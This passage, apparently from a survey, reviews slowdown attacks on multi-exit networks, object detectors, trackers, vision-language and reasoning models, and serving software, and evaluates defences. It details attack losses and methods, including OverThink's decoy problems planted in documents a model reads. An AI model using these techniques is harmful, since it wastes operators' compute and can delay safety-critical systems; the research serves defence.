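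TextFooler, an ordinary text attack, lowered efficacy in 16 of the 17 combinations and removed more than half of PastFuture's efficacy on three of five tasks. Coalson and colleagues call such attacks ineffective at causing slowdowns, which is fair for most of the DeeBERT results but understates the rest. TextFooler even made DeeBERT faster at matching questions. Coalson and colleagues attribute the PastFuture results to that model's sensitivity to any change in the input, not to TextFooler, but the slowdown is the same for someone running the model.

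The stopping rules may explain much of the difference. PABEE stops only after a run of exits that agree. An attack that changes the answer at some layers but not at others breaks the run, even if every exit is confident. Gu and colleagues describe a separate study of multi-exit BERT models that traced slowdowns to confidence rising and falling from layer to layer. That study also found that TextFooler and two other accuracy attacks slowed the models. The SAME attack, from "Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency", is designed to make exits disagree. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks*, part of its loss rewards each exit for disagreeing with the one before.

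TextFooler may also stop too soon to make the model confident. PGD uses all its steps to raise the loss, but TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. In a two-class task, the label changes at a probability of 50%, where confidence is lowest.

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable. PastFuture lost the most efficacy in absolute terms, but it also started with the highest score. On average, WAFFLE removed about 63% of DeeBERT's efficacy, 72% of PABEE's and 73% of PastFuture's. DeeBERT used BERT in these tests while the other two used ALBERT, so the stopping rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

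The altered texts are easier to spot than altered pictures. Of 100 texts that WAFFLE altered to slow DeeBERT, 84 had a subject and verb that didn't agree, and 31 had a changed name of a person, place or organisation. Changing more words didn't cause a greater slowdown. The accuracy attacks produced similar errors, so the kind of error doesn't explain why WAFFLE slows the models more. Bad grammar also makes the accuracy figures for the grammar task unreliable. If an attack makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, a model that labels it ungrammatical is right, but the test counts this as a mistake.

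Wrong answers again transferred better than slowdowns. On a question-matching task, texts made to slow PABEE on BERT barely lowered the efficacy of PABEE on ALBERT, from 0.36 to 0.34, but lowered its accuracy from 91% to 74%. Slowdowns transferred better between two copies of PastFuture trained separately on BERT, where efficacy fell from 0.51 to 0.33. Coalson and colleagues also tried 1,000 random words to find one that slows a model when added to the start of any film review. The best word lowered efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when they added it three times.

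### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Accuracy attack | Cost attack on a multi-exit model |
|---|---|---|
| Main victim | Whoever relies on the answer | Whoever pays for the computation or waits for it |
| Where it shows | In wrong answers | In running time, energy use and the exits used |
| Upper limit of harm | Set by what people do with a wrong answer | Set by the cost of running every layer, plus any delay this causes elsewhere |
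| Measure of success | Share of inputs with a wrong label | Fall in efficacy, or increase in cost over a normal input |
| Attacker's effort | One search per input, or one reusable pattern | Much the same, but one slow answer is usually worth less |

Accuracy attacks and cost attacks often harm different people. A company may pay a cloud provider to run a model and then sell the model's answers to customers. Hong and colleagues note that an attacker can use the accuracy-preserving version of DeepSloth to harm only whoever runs the model, or the original version to harm the customers as well.

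A cost attack is easier to measure than an accuracy attack. An operator rarely knows the correct answer to a new input but can always record which exit the model used. Some ordinary pictures need every layer, so one such input is weak evidence of an attack, but an unusual number from one user is more suspicious.

A model with efficacy e uses on average about 1 − e of its full computation, so an attack can multiply its computation by at most about 1/(1 − e). That limit is 4.3 times for VGG-16 (efficacy 0.77), 9 times for MSDNet (0.89), and only 1.3 times for PABEE (0.24), which had the lowest of the 17 starting scores in the WAFFLE tests. The limit is therefore highest for the models that save the most computation. Delay can grow by more than this if the extra work also sends data over a network, as it did on the split device. The harm from a wrong answer has no comparable limit, because it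 depends on what someone does with the answer.

Measuring success also requires a different baseline for each attack: the correct label for each input for an accuracy attack, and the normal running cost for a cost attack. Gu and colleagues warn that a very small baseline can make a ratio look alarming. In the split-device test, the 22-fold increase on CIFAR-10 was a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Whether that delay matters depends on how much time the rest of the system has to spare.

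Making the inputs takes about the same effort for both attacks. On one graphics card, Hong and colleagues needed 38 seconds to attack all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with PGD and 44 seconds with DeepSloth. The attacks differ in how many inputs the attacker needs. An attacker may need only one wrong answer to get a malicious file past a detector, but has to send many inputs to run up a bill, because each slow answer wastes only a few milliseconds. Gu and colleagues recommend counting failed attempts too, and separating the resources spent designing an attack from those spent on each use. They note that someone trying to delay a single action by a vehicle may not care how many resources the attack takes.

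## How do small changes make detectors and text generators do more work?

A multi-exit network does the most work when it runs all its layers. Attacks can add much more work to object detectors and text generators, because these do extra work for every box or word they produce. An attacker can slow a detector by making it report objects that aren't there, and can slow a text generator by keeping it from ending its answer. Reported slowdowns range from almost nothing to several hundred times and depend heavily on the software around the model.

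### How a detector removes duplicate boxes

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture. For every box it outputs a position, a size, a confidence that the box contains an object, and a probability for each class. Detectors usually propose several boxes for the same object, so many systems then run non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove the duplicates:

1. Discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold.
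2. Move the most confident remaining box to the list of results.
3. Measure how much each other box overlaps it, and delete those that overlap too much.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain.

The overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, NMS deletes the less confident one. If the boxes are shifted by 60 pixels instead, the overlap is 0.25 and NMS keeps both.

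Among n boxes, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. A hundred times as many boxes therefore means about ten thousand times as many pairs. This is the most that NMS could need. When many boxes overlap, each round deletes several at once, and a program that follows the steps above makes fewer comparisons.

*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) models the running time as constant up to a certain number of boxes and proportional to the square of the number beyond that. *Overload* (2023) explains that researchers had paid little attention to this running time because they tested detectors on clean pictures and powerful graphics cards, where NMS takes almost no time. Small devices have less computing power to spare.

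### Phantom boxes

*Phantom Sponges* describes a universal perturbation that adds false boxes to any picture. Its loss function is designed to make boxes confident enough to pass the first filter, to shrink them so that they overlap less and survive longer, and to keep the detections of real objects. *Overload* mainly tries to raise the boxes' confidence. It also targets separate tiles of the picture, and a grid of about 5 by 5 works best. On a small Nvidia computer running YOLOv5, a widely used detector, the *Overload* attack made a single picture take up to ten times as long to process.

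The number of boxes can grow much faster than the detector's running time. Gu and colleagues report that Groundswell, a later attack, raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000. This made about 36,000 times as many pairs of boxes, but the whole detector took only 2.7 times as long, 41.4 milliseconds instead of 15.2. The detector also found only 18% of the objects it had found before the attack. Under a weaker version of the attack, it found 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds.

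Phantom boxes add work, and any that survive NMS also count as false detections. Daedalus, which its designers presented as an accuracy attack, also shrinks boxes so that NMS can't remove the false ones. An attacker can therefore lower accuracy and add work at the same time more easily than on a multi-exit network, where a confident wrong answer reduces work.

Running time can also guide an attack on accuracy. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023), the attacker tries to hide an object from a detector that returns labels but no confidence scores. Lower confidence leaves fewer boxes for NMS to compare, so the response time partly reveals the missing scores. The attacker uses these timings to adjust the picture until the detector misses the object.

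### Are these attacks practical?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues introduce EVADE, a framework for testing how practical an attack is, and conclude that current NMS attacks are "just fantasy". They tested Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models, using three datasets and seven kinds of hardware. Gu and colleagues show that some of the study's conclusions rest on direct tests and others on inference.

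| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| Attacks made for one YOLO version or size don't work on another | Measured on attacked pictures |
| Universal patterns fail on a new dataset, even from one driving dataset to another | Measured on attacked pictures |
| Attacks still work after conversion to another file format | Measured on attacked pictures |
| NMS on a graphics card can't take long enough to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds | Inferred from timings with artificial boxes |
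| DetStorm, an attack without public code, has the same weaknesses as Phantom Sponges | Inferred from its similarity |

Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each machine with different numbers of artificial boxes, rather than timing every attack on every machine. They then compared the results with the number of boxes a detector can pass on. YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 boxes, or about 312 million pairs, and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, or about 32 million pairs. On an ordinary processor, the delay can reach 2 seconds at YOLOv5's limit but stays under 500 milliseconds at YOLOv8's.

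When Monteuuis and colleagues did run the attacks, they mainly counted the boxes that came out of NMS. By default, the software returns at most 300 boxes, however many go in, so this count doesn't measure how much work NMS did. The original papers had raised that limit to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most uses.

The transfer tests are the strongest part of the study, showing that an attacker needs to know the exact detector and the kind of pictures it will see. The claim that the delays are harmless depends on the deadline. Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds, measured on a graphics card, is well within a deadline of 100 milliseconds but exceeds the 30 milliseconds that its designers set for a self-driving car. Neither deadline applies to all vehicles, since a safe delay depends on speed, braking distance and what the car does when a result is late.

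### Overloading the tracker

A self-driving car also has to identify which boxes show the same object from one frame to the next. Many cars use a tracker that predicts where each known object will be, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and starts a new track for any box left over. If no box matches a track for a certain number of frames, the tracker deletes that track.

To match M tracks with N boxes, the tracker typically fills in a table of M × N scores and then finds the best overall pairing. With 20 of each, the table has 400 entries. With 1,700 tracks and 300 boxes, it has 510,000, and finding the best pairing can take even more work than filling in the table. If an attack adds 300 boxes to every frame that match no existing track, and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, about 9,000 false tracks could also accumulate.

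*SlowPerception* (2024) gives this as a reason to attack the tracker as well, because limits on the number of boxes make NMS itself hard to slow. SlowTrack, an attack on camera-based driving systems, made the tracking stage 453.8 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28.4 times slower. The gap between those figures follows from a simple formula. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

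1 + f(A − 1)

SlowTrack's two averages are consistent with a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the processing time. In a simulator, the car crashed in about 95% of SlowTrack's runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

The slowdown varies greatly with the equipment. Another test used a Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. There, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from about 21 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. This slowdown, a factor of about 43, was less than a tenth of the average in the original test. A standard score for tracking accuracy also fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so anyone checking the output would notice the problem.

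Newer detectors don't use NMS. Ultralytics removed it from YOLO26, the latest in its popular series of YOLO models, so that the network outputs its final boxes directly. But *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack on the tracker that processes these boxes. The tracker slowed down, while the detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal because it always does the same amount of work. With a universal perturbation and ε = 8/255, the usual budget for invisible changes, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker. It still finished every frame within the 33-millisecond deadline, so the attack did no practical harm. With ε = 32/255 and a different tracker, the system took up to 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline.

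Some attackers project visible patterns into the scene. SlowPerception caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds this way and led to collisions in 97% of simulated runs. DetStorm, which also uses a projector, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. These delays are long enough to be dangerous, but an attacker would need a projector at the right place on the road.

### Pictures that keep a model talking

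Suppose a model that describes pictures has a 5% chance of producing its end marker at each token. The average description is then 20 tokens long. If a perturbation lowers the chance to 0.5%, the average rises to 200 tokens, which takes ten times as many runs of the model.

NICGSlowDown, an attack from 2022, uses this mechanism against models that write captions. It changes a picture imperceptibly so that the end marker becomes less likely, and it increased the time per caption by up to 484%. Verbose Images, from 2024, attacks larger vision-language models and combines three loss terms:

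- one makes the end marker less likely at every step;
- one makes the model less certain about each next token, which draws it away from its usual short description;
- one makes the tokens differ more from each other, so that the text keeps moving on to something new.

Across four models, Verbose Images made the average output about eight times as long. Running time increased by factors ranging from about 2 for one model to 24 for another.

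Both attacks use the model's gradients. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) instead estimates them from queries, as black-box accuracy attacks do, and increases computation by up to 128%. This increase is smaller than theirs, so hiding the weights seems to protect a model considerably, though the experiments used different models and aren't directly comparable.

### A universal patch for video

Video models are harder to attack with faint noise, because they sample only some frames and average much of the detail away. An attacker also can't compute a new perturbation for every moment of a live video. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, therefore trained a single patch that replaces a small square in the corner of every frame. They used PGD and access to the model's weights, and their loss has three parts:

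- The first rewards the model for producing a long, repetitive target text, with extra weight on its opening tokens.
- The second penalises "Yes", "No" and the end marker as the first token, since the questions call for a one-word answer.
- The third penalises the end marker during the first K tokens.

The third part is

L_stop = (1/K) Σₖ −log(1 − pₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the model stops at token k. A probability of 0.9 contributes 2.3 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 contributes only 0.01, so lowering the loss makes the model carry on.

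The table shows results on driving videos, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer.

| Model | Usual tokens | Tokens under attack | Usual time | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 s | 9.38 s |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 s | 15.57 s |
| Video-LLaVA | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 s | 11.47 s |

The paper's abstract gives the slowdown as more than 15 times. For Qwen3-VL, the figures in the table work out to about 97 times, and the 15 seems to be the added delay in seconds. Both ratios depend heavily on the experimental setup. A normal answer was two tokens long and the limit was 512, so no attack could have lengthened it more than 256 times. Results also varied between experiments, with the same model averaging 173, 395 and 487 tokens on the same dataset.

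Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. With the target text alone, Qwen3-VL wrote 58 tokens. Adding the penalty on short answers raised this to 169. Adding the end-marker term as well raised it only to 173, evidently because the model usually continued the long text without that term once it had started.

The patch worked on driving videos from a second dataset, where answers averaged 487 tokens, but much less well on general videos, where they averaged 63. An additive perturbation within an L∞ budget failed, leaving the answer at two tokens. NICGSlowDown and Verbose Images, adapted to video, hardly worked either. Tang and colleagues describe the patch as inconspicuous, but it overwrites a square of 96 by 96 pixels, so it doesn't meet the usual condition that no pixel changes by much.

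Delays add up when a car sends a new question before the last one is answered. If each answer takes 15 seconds to produce and the car sends a question every 5 seconds, the first answer arrives 15 seconds after its question, the second 25 seconds after and the third 35 seconds after. A driver needs about 2.7 seconds to regain control of the car, according to the figure Tang and colleagues use, so any warning from such a system would come far too late.

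### Text that makes a model reason for longer

Small changes can also slow down text generators. NMTSloth, an attack on translation models, changes as little as one character or token so that the model delays its end marker and produces a longer output. This increased running time on an ordinary processor by 85% to 3,153%, a range that includes slowdowns about as large as those from the original sponge examples. The attack can make outputs this long because developers set high limits on output length. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical sentence needs.

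Reasoning models give an attacker more opportunity to add work, since they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the problem. OverThink, an attack from 2025, hides an unrelated reasoning problem in a public document that the model will read. The model works on the hidden problem as well as the user's question, but still gives the user a correct answer. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times with a general-purpose hidden problem, and by up to 7.8 times with one written to fit the document. The attacker never has to contact the model, and the user pays for the extra tokens.

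Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, automated the search for problems that make a model reason at length. They split ordinary problems into a list of premises and a final question, then ran a genetic algorithm:

1. Send each problem to the model and score the response by its length and by how many words suggest hesitation or second thoughts.
2. Keep the problems with the highest scores.
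3. Combine pairs by swapping their questions or one of their premises.
4. Delete some premises, add others from unrelated problems, and return to step 1.

A problem about the speed of a train might end with a question about the price of a bag of apples. Reasoning models often go over such problems again and again instead of responding that there is no answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, responses were up to 26.1 times the usual length. The attack works without access to a model's weights, and problems developed on a small open model also worked on large commercial ones.

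Headline figures in this area need careful reading. Gu and colleagues point out that the ratio of 286.7 reported for ReasoningBomb, another recent attack, compares the length of the model's output with the length of the attacker's own prompt. The attack produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions did.

### What remains of the adversarial example?

The attacks in this section keep very different things unchanged.

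| Attack | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| NICGSlowDown, Verbose Images | The picture, as far as a person can see |
| Phantom Sponges | Most detections of real objects |
| VIDDoS | Everything outside the patch |
| OverThink | The answer to the user's question |
| Inducing Overthink | Only the general form of a problem |

Keeping an altered input close to the original matters when someone other than the attacker supplies the input or might look at it. Neither is true when the attacker types a question into a chat service. Closeness also isn't needed to measure the success of an attack on running cost, because no correct label is involved.

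Some other limit has to take its place, or a request for a 10,000-word story would count as an attack. Gu and colleagues test whether an attack makes the system do much more internal work than ordinary inputs of the same size do under the same settings. They exclude problems that are simply hard. In practice, hard questions are difficult to tell from malicious ones, because the long responses they produce can look exactly alike.

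Attack methods have changed less than the definition of an adversarial example. Attackers still follow gradients when they can, as in VIDDoS, and otherwise rely on queries to the model, as in Inducing Overthink.

### Attacking the serving software

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that long outputs slowed other users only slightly. It tested vLLM, a common program for running language models for many users at once, with requests from LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition. Even when these made up 50–75% of all requests, other users waited about 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their answers, and each later token took about 7% longer.

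The reason is continuous batching. The server works on a batch of requests together, one token at a time, and gives a place to a waiting request as soon as any other finishes. An endless answer therefore occupies one place but doesn't hold up the rest. Wang and colleagues proved that, as long as the server has free memory and isn't close to full load, the average extra wait for a first token is at most

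(time to read the attacker's request) / (number of places in the batch)

If reading the request takes 320 milliseconds and the batch has 16 places, the extra wait is at most 20 milliseconds, however long the attacker's answer becomes. The attacker mostly slows their own request, and also pays for the longer answer if the service charges by the token.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the serving software is a better target than the model. The server stores intermediate results for every token of every active request, and this store can fill up. New requests, even short ones, then have to wait if the software serves requests in order. The server may also interrupt a request to free memory, and later has to repeat or reload the work already done. Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, first fills the store with long requests and then adds just enough to cause repeated interruptions. The attacker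 can't see how full the store is, but can estimate it from the delay between tokens, which grows as the store fills.

The attack made other users wait 75 to 742 times as long for a first token as under normal conditions. Compared with earlier attacks, it lengthened that wait by 20 to 280 times on average and cost the attacker 30–40% less. It still needs requests with long outputs, which use up memory that all users share, and attacks on the model are one way to produce them. The contrast between model and software is therefore somewhat overstated.

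Pictures with small perturbations can also overload a shared service. GateDrain targets systems that, like the split network DeepSloth attacked, send a picture from a device to the cloud when the device's prediction is uncertain. With ε = 8/255, it raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which slightly more than doubled the cloud's work. In a simulation of a service already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests became about ten times as long, even though the attacker sent no more pictures than before.

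## Do defences against misclassification also stop cost attacks?

Some defences against misclassification also help against cost attacks, but none does so reliably. Adversarial training weakens cost attacks on image networks but doesn't stop them, and results on language models conflict. Cleaning the input works well unless the attacker accounts for it. Only a hard cap on computation guarantees a limit on running cost, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

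### When one guarantee covers both

Take a multi-exit network that stops at the first exit where some class reaches a probability of at least T, with T above one half. Let p_y(x + δ) be the probability that the first exit gives to the correct class y. Suppose the defender could guarantee that

p_y(x + δ) ≥ T for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The network would then always stop at the first exit, so no attacker within the budget could add any computation. It would also always answer y, because the probabilities add up to 1 and two classes can't both have more than one half. This argument and the variations on it below are inferences from how such networks stop, not published results.

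Weaker guarantees cover only one of the two. The table shows what an attacker could still do if T is 0.9.

| What the defender guarantees | What the attacker can still cause | Label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class has at least 90% at the first exit | Nothing that matters | Fixed | Fixed |
| The correct class ranks first at every exit | 60% on the correct class, so the network continues | Fixed | Not fixed |
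| Some class has at least 90% at the first exit | 95% on a wrong class | Not fixed | Fixed |

Defences against misclassification try to keep the correct class in first place, regardless of how far ahead it is.

T has to be above one half. If T were 0.4, the first exit could assign a probability of 40% to the correct class and 50% to a wrong one, and the network would stop with the wrong answer. For inputs that normally stop at a later exit, a guarantee at that exit limits the computation, but an attacker could still make an earlier exit confident in a wrong class, so the defender would have to rule that out too.

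Randomised smoothing, which proves that the most common label among noisy copies of an input can't change within a certain radius, shows how far apart the two guarantees can be. Suppose an exit used the winning label's share of the noisy copies, p, as its confidence. By the worst-case formula for smoothing, that share stays at or above T as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(T))

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and T = 0.9, the label is safe against perturbations up to a length of about 1.16, but the early exit is safe only up to about 0.52. Such a network would be impractical anyway, since classifying hundreds of noisy copies takes far more computation than an early exit saves.

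The stopping rule also matters. PABEE, for example, stops when several exits in a row agree, however confident they are. If the defender could guarantee the correct label at each of those exits, the amount of computation would be fixed too. Guaranteeing only the final answer would not be enough, because the early exits could still disagree.

### Adversarial training on images

Hong and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects a multi-exit network from DeepSloth, their attack that lowers confidence at every early exit. They first trained an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images attacked with ten steps of PGD. They then added exits and trained those on attacked images as well, using a different attack each time. Each table cell gives efficacy, then accuracy.

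| Attack used to train the exits | No attack | PGD | PGD on all exits, "average" version | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 0.77, 89% | 0.79, 29% | 0.85, 10% | 0.01, 13% |
| PGD | 0.61, 72% | 0.55, 38% | 0.64, 23% | 0.33, 70% |
| PGD, "average" version | 0.53, 72% | 0.47, 36% | 0.47, 35% | 0.32, 70% |
| PGD, "max" version | 0.57, 72% | 0.51, 37% | 0.54, 30% | 0.32, 70% |
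| DeepSloth | 0.74, 72% | 0.71, 38% | 0.82, 14% | 0.44, 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61, 73% | 0.55, 38% | 0.63, 23% | 0.33, 70% |

Training the exits on PGD examples protected the network's accuracy almost completely from DeepSloth. Accuracy under attack was 70%, two percentage points below the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the attack still cut efficacy from 0.61 to 0.33, removing nearly half of the computation saved by exiting early. The correct class usually still ranked first, but by too small a margin for the network to stop at an early exit.

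Training on DeepSloth examples gave the best efficacy of any defended network, with or without an attack, but somewhat less protection against accuracy attacks. Under the "average" version of PGD, accuracy was 14%, compared with 23% after PGD training and 10% with no defence. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy was 38%, no worse than for the other defended networks, perhaps because they all started from the same PGD-trained VGG-16. Training on both kinds of example gave almost the same results as training on PGD alone.

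Whether the defence saves computation overall depends on how often someone attacks. Going by the efficacy scores, PGD training raises the average cost of an ordinary picture from about 23% to 39% of the full computation, and lowers that of an attacked one from 99% to 67%. If a share q of the pictures comes from an attacker, the two networks cost the same when

23 + 76q = 39 + 28q

which gives q = 1/3. Below that share, the defended network uses more computation than the undefended one. After DeepSloth training, the corresponding share is only about 7%. Both networks also lose 17 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which would rule them out for many uses.

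Hong and colleagues conclude that the defence may have to come from outside the model, for instance by flagging users whose inputs pass the early exits unusually often. That could work for a public service with user accounts, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had tampered with the camera that supplies the pictures, which is one of the situations they consider.

Adversarial training also covers only inputs close to the training data. The sponge pictures that Müller and Quiring studied are nearly uniform in colour and don't have to resemble an ordinary photograph, so there is little reason to expect training on small perturbations to help. Müller and Quiring also found that fine-tuning a network on fairly uniform pictures can produce more zeros inside it, which they suggest as a way to save energy on ordinary data. This might also weaken the attack, but that would need a separate test.

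### Language models and object detectors

Coalson and colleagues tried adversarial training on PABEE, set to stop once six exits agreed. They attacked 20% of the texts in each training batch with either A2T, a fast gradient-based attack on accuracy, or a version of A2T designed to slow the model down. On two tasks, the trained models had an efficacy of 0.04 with or without an attack, compared with 0.24 and 0.37 for the original models. Attacks no longer slowed the trained models down, but only because exiting early already saved them almost no computation.

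A2T training didn't protect accuracy against TextFooler either. The attack cut the trained models' accuracy from 81% to 8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 92% to 5% on film reviews. The original models kept 34% and 22% accuracy under the same attack.

Coalson and colleagues then let the models stop after only two exits agreed. One of the four models they trained this way had an efficacy of 0.65, and no attack changed its speed or accuracy. However, its accuracy was 53% on a task with two possible answers, and a model that gave every text the same answer would look just as robust.

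A later study by Kamala Varma and co-authors had more success. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, Varma's team fine-tuned multi-exit BERT models on texts with about 20% of the words randomly swapped or replaced with synonyms. Under SlowBERT, another slowdown attack, the average exit layer then fell from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than for ordinary text. Accuracy on ordinary text dropped by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

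These two results conflict less than they appear to. Coalson and colleagues' models mostly kept their ordinary accuracy but stopped exiting early, while Varma's still exited early but lost accuracy. The studies also used different attacks and training texts, so it is hard to isolate one cause. Random changes may be easier to learn from, whereas texts that an attack has chosen to confuse the model may leave the predictions at its early exits too uncertain to agree six times in a row.

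Results are more encouraging for object detectors. The training method in *Can't Slow me Down* targets phantom boxes. It uses the detector's confidence that a box contains an object as a stand-in for running time, and concentrates on the picture's background. Gu and colleagues report that the method raised an attacked detector's speed from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX computer.

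The difference probably arises because higher confidence reduces computation in one kind of model and increases it in the other. A multi-exit network does less work when it is confident, so its defender has to train it to stay confident about altered inputs, which is difficult. A detector does less work when its confidence is low, because it discards low-confidence boxes before comparing the rest for duplicates. Its defender only has to train it to keep classifying altered background as background. Phantom boxes are also errors, so the same training can improve both accuracy and speed.

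### Cleaning the input

If a perturbation causes the extra computation, removing it should bring the computation back to normal. Coalson and colleagues tested this on texts altered by WAFFLE, their slowdown attack, using 50 texts from each of two tasks. They asked ChatGPT to fix the texts, then gave the results to PastFuture, another multi-exit language model.

| Task | Accuracy before and after rewriting | Average exit before and after rewriting |
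|---|---|---|
| Judging how two sentences are related | 54% → 66% | 11.5 → 7.5 |
| Matching questions | 56% → 80% | 9.6 → 7.1 |

The rewriting helped with both problems, although accuracy stayed well below the 86% and 92% that the model scored on ordinary test sets. Grammarly, a grammar checker, made almost no difference, raising accuracy by at most four percentage points and moving the average exit by at most 0.1.

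Grammarly's failure also counts against part of Coalson and colleagues' explanation for the slowdowns. They call subject-verb disagreement, which they found in most of the altered texts they checked, one of the root causes. If bad grammar were the main cause, correcting it should have restored the early exits. Odd word choices may matter more. In one altered text, "the center of the earth" became "the facilities of the planet", which contains no grammatical error for a checker to correct.

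Rewriting every text with ChatGPT is impractical as a defence. ChatGPT is far larger than the 12-layer model it protects, so running it on every text would take much more computation than the early exits save. It also writes its answer one token at a time, which would give an attacker a new target. WAFFLE was not designed to survive rewriting.

Cleaning pictures takes much less computation. DefQ, a defence that Han Qiu and co-authors published in 2023, adapts JPEG compression to remove DeepSloth perturbations. JPEG describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step size. If the step size is 20 and the attack raises a pattern's strength from 40 to 48, rounding returns it to 40. DefQ uses larger steps for the patterns that DeepSloth changes most, and a camera can apply them as part of the compression it already does.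 Gu and colleagues report that DefQ brought the rate of early exits back to at least 85% on three networks.

Two general-purpose methods also worked against attacks on detectors. *Latency NMS Attacks* tested PDM-Pure, a purifier that uses an image generator to remove perturbations and was not designed with cost attacks in mind. Four attacks had made YOLOv8n, a small detector, output 152 to 300 boxes. After purification, it output 5 boxes for all four, the same as for ordinary pictures. JPEG compression did nearly as well on YOLOv8n, except against the Overload attack, where 55 boxes remained. On other models, JPEG compression was less consistent.

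These tests counted the detector's output boxes but did not measure its running time. Fewer boxes probably went into the duplicate check as well, since the purifier acts before the detector runs. More direct evidence comes from a method that randomly changes the picture's height. On an attacked YOLOv5 detector, it cut the time spent removing duplicates by up to 90%.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

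None of these tests let the attacker design the perturbation with the cleaning step in mind. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) did allow this for its attack on systems that send a picture from a small device to the cloud when the device is unsure. The attack pushes the device's two most likely classes close together.

The researchers tested twelve ways of cleaning pictures before the device processed them: JPEG compression at three quality levels, rounding of colour values at three levels, random noise at three strengths, median filtering of neighbouring pixels, random resizing, and a combination of rounding and filtering. The device normally sent 46.3% of pictures to the cloud. When the attacker did not account for the cleaning step, strong JPEG compression worked best, but the device still sent 85.6% of the attacked pictures.

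The attacker then adapted, using the two techniques that had broken accuracy defences in 2018. It used EOT, with eight draws per step, against the random methods and BPDA against the rest. The share of pictures sent to the cloud rose to at least 99.8% for all twelve methods. Repeating the attacks from other random starting points changed the results by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

The cleaning also made the system worse when nobody was attacking it. The stronger settings lowered the device's accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of pictures it sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, since degrading a picture lowers the device's confidence. An operator who used this defence would suffer some of the effects of an attack all the time and still have no protection against a competent attacker.

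The attack is hard to clean away partly because it needs only tiny changes to a picture. With no defence, changing each colour value by at most one step (1/255) sent at least 99.9% of pictures to the cloud. Random noise sixteen times that size sent only 90.9%.

DefQ's designers conjectured that an adaptive attacker would fail because rounding leaves no useful gradient. The GateDrain results make this conjecture unlikely to hold, although they come from a different kind of system and from ordinary JPEG, not DefQ's specially chosen step sizes. PDM-Pure deserves similar caution, because diffusion purifiers also seemed to protect classifiers until researchers calculated the purifiers' gradients correctly.

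### Where a cap has to sit

A hard cap limits how many boxes, tokens or other items the system will process, whoever supplied them, so it doesn't depend on detecting an attack. But it limits the running cost of a step only if it takes effect before the system does the work.

Limiting the number of boxes an object detector returns can bring its output close to normal without reducing the computation. The tests in *Latency NMS Attacks* also lowered this limit from 300 to 10, and the four attacks then left 6 to 8 boxes in the output, close to the normal number. However, the software applies the limit after it has compared the boxes and removed the duplicates. If 19,000 boxes enter that step, there are about 180 million pairs to consider under either limit. Allowing only the 1,000 most confident boxes to enter would leave fewer than 500,000 pairs.

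Gu and colleagues explain in their survey that a program could save work by stopping as soon as it had kept 10 boxes, but that the widely used software they describe finishes the whole comparison before shortening the list. The lower output limit protects later stages, which receive fewer boxes, but it also discards real objects in any scene that contains more than 10.

Limiting the length of a text generator's output also limits its computation, because the model runs once for each token it writes. With a limit of 500 tokens, it runs at most 500 times, however the attacker phrases the request. The output limit doesn't cover the computation needed to read a long input, so input length needs a separate limit.

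In one study that the survey describes, telling models to reason concisely shortened responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But a model can still exceed the requested length, and a malicious user can remove or alter the instruction. Software that stops the model after a set number of tokens enforces a limit, even when detectors miss the attack. ReasoningBomb, an attack that provokes very long reasoning, got past three kinds of detector more than 98% of the time.

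### Capping a tracker

Trackers are harder to protect because false tracks build up from frame to frame, even when a cap limits the number of boxes in each frame.

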